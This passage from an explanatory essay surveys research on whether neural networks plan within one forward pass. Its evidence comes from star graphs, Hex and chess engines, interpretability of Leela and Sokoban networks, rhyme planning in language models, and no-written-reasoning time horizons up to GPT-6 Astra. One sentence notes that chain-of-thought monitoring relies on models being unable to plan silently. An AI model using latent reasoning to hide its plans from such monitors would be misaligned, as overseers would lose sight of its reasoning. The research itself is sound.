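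The language models no longer had this difficulty when they wrote the steps down. Xu and colleagues trained them to write the route from the goal back to the first point. The models learned this within about 20 weight updates and were then almost perfect even at depth 20. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, but failed on some with many branches.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

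These networks may guess on deep graphs even if the plan fits into a forward pass, because training may never find the weights that solve the task. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while searching a graph. Eight layers are therefore enough for 33 steps if the network is wide enough, but the small eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained learned to look only three steps ahead. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training finds a search method covers only two-layer transformers and carefully chosen training graphs.

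Several of their other results also point to a problem of discovery. Increasing the small transformer to 16 or 32 layers didn't get it past depth 3. Training it on written routes did help, when the written points were then removed one at a time until it had to give the answer immediately. On graphs with two branches, it could then trace six steps in a single pass. With three or more branches, this method got no further than depth 3, perhaps because the network was too small.

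The larger models' failures look more like training that happened to miss the strategy in some runs than like networks running out of computation. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on graphs with four or five branches but did no better than guessing on graphs with two or three. A network that had run out of computation should have done better on the smaller graphs.

Networks therefore seem to use the local rule because training finds it first, not because it uses less computation. Naming a neighbour of the centre reduces the error immediately, while most of a planning method does nothing until the rest is in place. This weakens the simple argument that networks rely on heuristics because they have too little computation for each output.

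Limited computation per pass still matters, but less directly. Training can correct each step a model writes down, but only the result of a plan made within a single pass. A limit that forces models to spread their reasoning over several passes can therefore make planning easier to learn. Xu and colleagues think this helps researchers who monitor AI systems by reading their chain of thought, because a model that can't discover deep plans silently has to write them out.

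Other ways of training could change that. Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction. Ordinary training data also contain problems of many lengths, so they may be closer to the mix that Saparov and colleagues used than to graphs of a single depth. But Saparov and colleagues deliberately removed useful heuristics from their graphs, which nobody does for ordinary text.

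### When training can do the tracing

The star graphs above change with every example, so a network can't learn the routes in advance. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead used one fixed star graph with up to 50,000 points. The network never saw the graph in a prompt, but learned its individual links in training, along with the first point of the route for three quarters of the branches. On the remaining branches, whose full routes it had never seen, it named the first point with up to 100 per cent accuracy, even on routes of up to ten links.

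Training had moved the network's internal representations of points on the same branch close together. The network could therefore find the first point on a route by checking which of the centre's neighbours was closest to the goal. This took about one step, even when the route had many links. If the network had stored each link separately, it would have had to follow the links one after another. The representations moved together even when the network trained only on single links. This is a clear case of precomputation, and it works because every question uses the same graph.

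### Training in place of search in Hex

Board games fall between these two cases. The rules stay the same, so much of what a program learns is useful every time it plays, but most games soon reach a position nobody has seen before. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the amount of search that training can replace in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

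Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, which combines a network with search much as AlphaGo does and trains the network only on games it plays against itself using search. Jones then took networks from different points in training and varied how much they could search during play. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. This trade-off held until the search covered only a single position.

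Suppose the original training took as much computation as playing a million moves. Ten times as much training would add the computation of nine million moves, but each move would then take only a fifteenth as much computation as before. After about 9.6 million moves, the computation saved would equal the computation added in training.

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. Hex on a small board may be unusually favourable to training, though, since a network could learn to play it perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. The training also relied on search, so the result shows that search during training can replace search during play, but not that a program can do without search altogether.

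### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of a chess engine's search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the value of each legal move in each position from ten million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor over 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer scores every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest score without searching the moves that could follow.

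The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was lower, at 2299, because a rating depends on the opponents. It also solved 95 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, and it can't have memorised most of the answers, because only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

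Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament in which AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, played with and without search. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should get about three quarters of the possible score against them.

| Player | Network picks the move directly | Network scores each option | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
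| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

The transformer finished about 400 points below the engine it learned from, and the other two programs lost 440 to 480 points when they could only score the options one move ahead. Picking a move directly in a single pass was even weaker.

Networks that play without search have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) trained a network with 191 million weights to imitate Leela Chess Zero and choose moves without search. Putting the network back into the full program, which does search, made that program stronger too, and versions of it won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. Better precomputation can therefore make search more effective as well as replace it.

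Search still raises a network's rating a great deal, although each increase in search adds less than the one before. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports on a network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how these networks learn. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network trained to imitate a searching player learns from the positions such a player reaches. When the network plays without search, it makes different mistakes and reaches positions its training covered less well. Training the network on games it plays without search removes this mismatch, so the present gap doesn't set a firm limit on what a forward pass can do.

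A version of Leela's network with only 15 layers plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Its playing strength alone can't show whether it relies on heuristics or plans several moves ahead within a single forward pass.

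## What interpretability finds inside trained networks

To find out whether Leela's network plans ahead, researchers have to examine its activations. This is called interpretability, and most of the evidence in this area comes from two of its tools, probes and interventions.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as the move the network will play two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. But the network may not use the information, or the probe may have learned to compute the answer itself. To rule out the second possibility, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations during a forward pass and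 observe the output. If altering a plan in the activations makes the network carry out the altered plan, the plan helps to cause its behaviour. A large change can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to plans, so researchers compare the result with the effect of random changes. Even a clear result doesn't show how the network arrived at the plan. It could have compared alternatives, followed one chain of moves, or recalled a familiar pattern.

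### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the 15-layer version of Leela's network, playing without search. The network has 109 million weights and treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine the activations of one square at a time. At the end of the pass, it scores each move from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations of the squares involved.

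The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for those, and the puzzles that the full network got wrong. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to a player who misses the rook move, which is the third move of the sequence, counting both sides.

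For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered copy, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly affected the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the full network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the third move lands, the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else) fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also tried the other squares, except the altered square and the one where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons. The most sensitive of these 61 squares in each puzzle gave an average fall of only 0.55, which would reduce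 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The network must also move this information to where it chooses the first move. Each attention step consists of several parallel parts called heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in a forward pass, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had much less effect.

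Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers blocked those heads from carrying information away from that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested this way. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

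Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its next one. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. The researchers also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

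*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network looks further ahead and considers more than one line. Probes could read the fifth move fairly well, but the seventh only slightly better than probes on a random network. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found also mattered for these later moves, which suggests that the network uses the same mechanism at different distances. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, Cruz corrupted the squares involved in one line, and the network often switched to the other. This is closer to search than anything in the earlier study, because the network must have had some information about both lines to switch so readily.

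But the results depended heavily on the kind of position. The layer-12 head was important when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. It mattered much less for most other patterns, and when all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the other two moves, changing the activations on that square also had no significant direct effect, even though probes could decode the reply. A textbook search would handle all these positions the same way and depend on the opponent's best reply.

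A mixture of learned patterns and calculation would explain this better. Sacrificing a knight, having a pawn take it and then giving mate with a rook is a common combination, and a network could recognise the whole sequence from its geometry. The third move's square would then matter even if the network had never worked through the moves in order. The experiment on the rook heads is evidence against recognition alone, because the network needed to process what the rook would do after it arrived. Nobody has shown how much of the look-ahead the network calculates and how much it recognises.

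### Correct moves that later layers discard

Look-ahead can find the right move without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations after each of Leela's layers straight to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows roughly which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In one puzzle, early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and only the final output favoured the winning knight sacrifice. Play improved most at the end. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1117 after layer 11, then to 2268 after the last three layers.

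In many puzzles, though, an intermediate layer found the correct move and a later layer replaced it. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Changing the third move's square affected the correct move's probability much as it did in solved puzzles, and probes could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it played.

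The correct move was a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in about two thirds of them the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network generally preferred safe moves. They measured how much its choice of moves depended on features such as threats from the opponent, then shifted the activations in layer 13 so that those threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

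The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and that search would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the right move in these puzzles, so the training objective didn't favour the quiet move. A heuristic that is right in most positions overrode a correct calculation. Playing strength therefore understates how much look-ahead the network does, and finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict its moves.

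### Sokoban networks with time to think

Leela's network has 15 layers for each decision, whereas the Sokoban networks are recurrent, so they can continue a computation over several moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave them a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. The researchers trained the networks using only rewards and didn't supply a simulator of the game or a search procedure. After a billion training steps, the best version solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96 per cent for the best network without recurrence.

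In Sokoban a wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to think before moving. Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Each step added nine sequential layer runs, so ten steps added 90. Success on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5 per cent without further training. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

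Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. Their networks met all three conditions, but a network could also meet them by gradually correcting an initial estimate, without forming a plan. Later researchers had to look inside the networks to find out whether they contained a plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they formed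 routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grew during the first few moves of a level. Some extended forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and the network could extend several at once. It also corrected routes. In some levels, it first routed two boxes to the same target and then rerouted one of them. In others, it started with a short route that wouldn't work because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, then switched to a longer one.

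To test whether these arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They changed the activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short path and an arrow toward the long one. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent for random changes of similar size. The same method redirected a box's route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, also well above the rate for random changes.

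### The corridor test

Bush and colleagues also tested how much thinking a longer plan needs. In their test levels, a box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level impossible to finish. To finish, the agent has to push the first box out of the way first.

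With a corridor two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. During these steps, the arrows spread backward from the far end of the corridor. When they reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent stopped trying to push the first box onto the target.

In a related set of 200 levels, the network solved none without extra time and most with it. Bush and colleagues could partly replace the extra time by adding the missing piece of the plan themselves, an arrow for stepping into the corridor. The network could then solve levels it would otherwise have failed, so its short-sighted play came from an unfinished plan rather than a fixed preference for the nearest reward.

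The network may plan by spreading out from the goal one move at a time. Going from 2 squares to 14 took three more steps, or about four squares per step. Each step includes three rounds of the layers, so the plan advances by little more than one square per round. A network that doubled its reach each round would need hardly any extra time for the longer corridors. In this case the limit on computation per move does cause short-sighted choices, and lifting it removes them.

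An ordinary transformer can't run extra passes before it produces a token, so these results don't show that plans of this length fit into one forward pass. However, Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

### Is the Sokoban network searching?

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network and tested it on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 moves ahead. When they changed the direction the probe read for a box, the box moved in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. Many failures were changes that would have pushed the box into a dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent.

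Taufeeque and colleagues' changes to the agent's own path worked only 7 per cent of the time, far less often than in the hand-built levels that Bush and colleagues used. This may be because the network mainly plans for the boxes and works out its own movements from those plans. Another possibility is that changing one square leaves the rest of the old plan in place, and the network then repairs the damage. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

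The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, which a network would need to pick the best of several, and couldn't find one. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found that extra time didn't help the network most on the levels where A* had to examine more positions. They have low confidence in their conclusion, since the network could be using a different kind of search.

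It is hard to tell whether a network is searching, partly because simple rules can combine to look like search. Suppose a network applies one rule at every square: if a neighbouring square is on a route to the target and no wall is in the way, draw an arrow toward it. The rule is only a heuristic, but when the network applies it repeatedly at every square, the arrows trace a route back from the target. If a second rule erases one of two conflicting arrows, the network will appear to compare two plans and reject one.

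Bush and colleagues also tested the network on unusual levels. It still produced sensible routes when there were five or six boxes instead of the four it had trained with, and even when the agent wasn't on the board. When a new wall blocked a route partway through a level, it found a way round. It could not have memorised these routes. But when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network kept to the longer one in two of five examples. A search for the best route should have found the shortcut, while a process that repairs a route until it works would keep the longer route, since it still worked. The network clearly computes plans for the level it is given, but it may be improving one plan at a time instead of choosing among several.

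### Arithmetic from partial rules

Language models can also get correct answers without using the method we would expect. Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each apply a partial rule. A unit may respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range, when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the result has a certain form. One unit in layer 30 raises the probability of answers such as 5, 005 and 905.

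For example, such rules could together produce the right answer to 37 + 48. One rule might favour answers between 80 and 89, because of the rough size of the two numbers. Another might favour answers that end in 5, because the two numbers end in 7 and 8. Neither rule can do the sum alone, but 85 is the only answer that both favour. The network can apply all the rules at the same time, without carrying a digit from one column to the next.

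*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in an even simpler task. It tests whether seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, can tell which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The reliable method is to convert both to the same unit and compare them. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply when the quantities were close.

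Two clues are available without any conversion: which number is larger and which unit is larger. For example, 110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. Mistakes clustered where the two clues roughly cancelled out. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to use different sets of features to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. The table gives the share of the variation that each set explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. "Close" means that the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

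| Features used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference in size | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities, converted to one scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The last row uses only two yes-or-no facts. They are the same for 110 cm and 1.2 m as for 150 cm and 1.2 m, even though the correct answers differ. For close comparisons, these two facts predicted the model's preference well, while the true difference in size barely predicted it. Changing the activations that track the difference in number or unit also shifted the answer more effectively than changing those that track the converted quantities.

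A shortage of serial steps does not explain this heuristic well. On a logarithmic scale, the exact comparison is a sum of four terms, two for the numbers and two for the units, which the model could compute in a few layers once it had those terms. Extracting precise values from the digits may be harder. But the result fits the star-graph experiments, in which networks learned a rule that was easy to find and often right, even when a better method would have fitted into a single forward pass.

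### Planning a rhyme

Some evidence points to planning in language models. In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit" in the activations before the model wrote the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they altered this representation, the model changed both the final word and the words that led up to it.

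In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that the change in the earlier words is the important part. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its tokens far in advance even though the model doesn't plan. They therefore set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that make the future word fit. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" did not cause it to write "is".

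They looked for both kinds in Qwen3 models of different sizes, starting with a task that needs only a very short plan. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model has to have the noun ready first. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and only models with at least 14 billion succeeded consistently.

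The smaller models could work out the later word but didn't use it in time to choose the words before it. In a similar task about how many dogs are left, they could calculate that the answer was 1 but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used an auxiliary model that rewrites the activity of each feed-forward step as a list of features, most of them zero for any given text and each meant to stand for one concept. Before the model with 14 billion weights wrote "an", features for "accountant" were active, and they activated other features that make "an" more likely. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made the right article much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a".

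This difference between "a" and "an" suggests how planning and heuristics work together. "A" is the more common article, so a model that writes it by default will usually be right, and the plan matters only when the default is wrong. Larger models activate the planning features more reliably than middle-sized ones, which have the same mechanism but often don't activate it.

The "accountant" features make "an" more likely mostly through an intermediate step, not directly as part of a stock phrase, which would involve no planning. When Hanna and Ameisen changed these features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The stock-phrase explanation is also less plausible for "there is 1 dog left". Still, the plan is only two words long, and nothing suggests that the model compares it with other plans.

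### Rhymes without much preparation

The Qwen3 models did worse at longer plans. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent with a perfect rhyme. When it rhymed successfully, there was usually little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and then produced a matching word.

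Hanna and Ameisen tested this at the end of the first line by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, so these features cause later words. But the models didn't write the rest of the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. When steered toward that rhyme, a model was no more likely to reach it from the line it had written under steering than from the original line. This meets the condition for forward planning but not for backward planning.

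In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model activated a feature for the coming word slightly early and used it to write a short phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers activated features like these while the models were continuing ordinary stories, the larger models were more likely to adapt the words leading up to the coming word to fit it. Models of this size may therefore have an early ability to plan a few words ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have had a more developed ability, but it differs from the Qwen3 models in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference.

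Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their errors. Planning for "an accountant" and planning for a rhyme need different mechanisms, and a small model may have room only for the one that helps it more often. They also point to the practice of giving models the correct earlier tokens during training, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for failures on star graphs. A model that wrongly predicts "a" in training is still given "an" before it predicts "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may create more pressure to plan.

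### How far ahead the activations reach

A model that writes out its reasoning could still have worked out the answer before it starts writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in a chain of thought. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

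When the smaller model had to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times, the probes predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy jumped to over 90 per cent. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probes could predict the answer only once the model had traced the path. On easier questions, such as general knowledge, they could often roughly predict the answer from the start. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this as an initial answer, based on familiar patterns, that the model then checks or corrects as it writes.

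A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might be present in a form the probe can't detect. But the models also did little better than guessing when they had to answer the counting and loop questions without written steps, which supports the probe results.

Extra layers seem to add less to a model's computation per step than one might expect. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Layers in the second half of a model changed the activations much less than those in the first half, and skipping one of them did less damage. They found no evidence that models used more layers for questions with more steps, as would be expected if models used their layers to build long chains of reasoning. They also matched the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper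 one, and the best matches were at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spread a similar computation over more layers.

In Leela's network, by contrast, the last three layers added more playing strength than the first twelve, so unused depth is not a general feature of transformers. Language models may leave depth unused because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a long chain of steps. In these models, many of the serial steps counted in the upper bounds on depth are therefore probably used for fine adjustments rather than planning.

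### What makes a network plan

The networks interpretability researchers have examined use both heuristics and planning, often for the same decision. Planning is strongest in Sokoban. In chess, look-ahead competes with a preference for safe moves. In the language models studied so far, the default is usually right, and short plans correct it when it is wrong. No one has yet clearly shown that a network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though Cruz's experiments with alternative lines of play come close.

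Within the Qwen3 family, planning increased with size, but size can't be the main factor across different kinds of network. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and plans dozens of moves ahead, while a Qwen3 model with 8 billion, about 6,000 times as many, often fails to choose an article to suit the next word. The Sokoban network only plays Sokoban, where a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and it can spread the work of forming a plan over several moves. A language model has to learn planning alongside many other things, and it usually does almost as well without planning.

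## What frontier models can do without written reasoning

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the most capable language models because the companies that make them don't release the weights. But they can make a model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and see how hard the questions must be before it fails. This measures how much the model can work out in its activations, though it doesn't show how the model does it.

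### How to measure a time horizon

In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, began to describe models by their time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks were mostly software jobs, and METR did not limit how much reasoning the models could write out.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to answers given without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. Their prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

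Ward and colleagues also gave each question a human solving time, the average time a person would take with pencil, paper and a calculator but no language model. They had real data for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times, with some human times as a guide.

They then fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results, which can be written as

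chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the human solving time, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Success falls gradually, so a model with h at 19 minutes and s at 0.55 would get 80 per cent of 90-second questions right and still get 22 per cent of three-hour questions right.

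Ward and colleagues also measured the questions in reasoning tokens, because human time is an odd unit for a neural network. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions it never solved.

### Three minutes, doubling every year

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. The horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. The horizon in tokens had doubled every 437 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

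Much of a chain of thought is wording, checking and false starts, and a wide network can often do in parallel what a written solution does line by line. So the 1,500 tokens don't mean that GPT-5.5 does the computation of 1,500 forward passes in one.

With written reasoning, progress has been about twice as fast. METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks. Over three years, that would multiply the horizon by about 65, compared with about 8 for a doubling time of 373 days. METR's trend also seems to have sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

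According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a pass. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) likewise thinks that long chains of thought, which models learn to write through reinforcement learning, probably explain a recent speed-up in overall AI progress. Limited computation per pass could explain this pattern, but so could written steps being easier to train, as they were on star graphs.

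The gap between the two trends is uncertain. The interval of 167 to 691 days includes 182 days, the doubling time for METR's software tasks, and those tasks differ from the benchmarks in more than the use of chain of thought. However, when Ward and colleagues split their questions by subject, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than METR's.

Even a yearly doubling is much faster than the growth in serial depth, which Sheffield and colleagues expect to stay slow for ordinary transformers. So most of the improvement in immediate answers probably comes from models using their layers better or knowing more, rather than having more layers.

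### What the minutes leave out

A model may answer a three-minute question immediately because it has seen the answer before. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, though many depend on reasoning. An earlier study by Ryan Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), checked for memorised answers by comparing results on easy and hard mathematics problems. A model that is solving the problems should do worse on the hard ones. On past papers from well-known American competitions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent right without written reasoning, and did equally well on easy and hard problems. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 other problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest from little-known Hungarian school competitions. On these, the model's success rate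 fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

The estimated human times are another weak point, since a language model supplied many of them. But the trend changed little when Ward and colleagues kept only the questions with measured times, or when they left out any single model.

Some of the benchmarks also allow more than one forward pass. A model that writes a program can use each line as an intermediate result for the next, much like a chain of thought. The main figure of 3 minutes therefore comes from questions with short answers. The growth rate stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues added tasks with longer answers and tasks in which the model acts over several turns.

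The figures may be too low because modern models are trained to reason in writing before they answer. Answering immediately is therefore an unusual task for them, and better prompts might improve their results.

None of these checks can distinguish planning from heuristics. Partial rules like those models use for arithmetic would produce the same horizon as careful calculation if they gave the right answers. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to choose among several visible options, but probably not to make complicated long-term plans.

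### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which does far better without written reasoning than expected from the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

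*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, which made its time horizon hard to estimate because fitting the curve requires questions that the model fails. Fitting the curve directly gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They concluded that the true horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

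A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That seems reasonable, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the result. The estimate is about an hour with one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, and about 16 minutes with twenty.

The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret. The last column of this table gives a separate horizon for each kind of task, and each horizon is the median of 2,000 fits to resampled data.

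| Task | GPT-5.5, per cent right | Astra, per cent right | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern) | 1 | 55 | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
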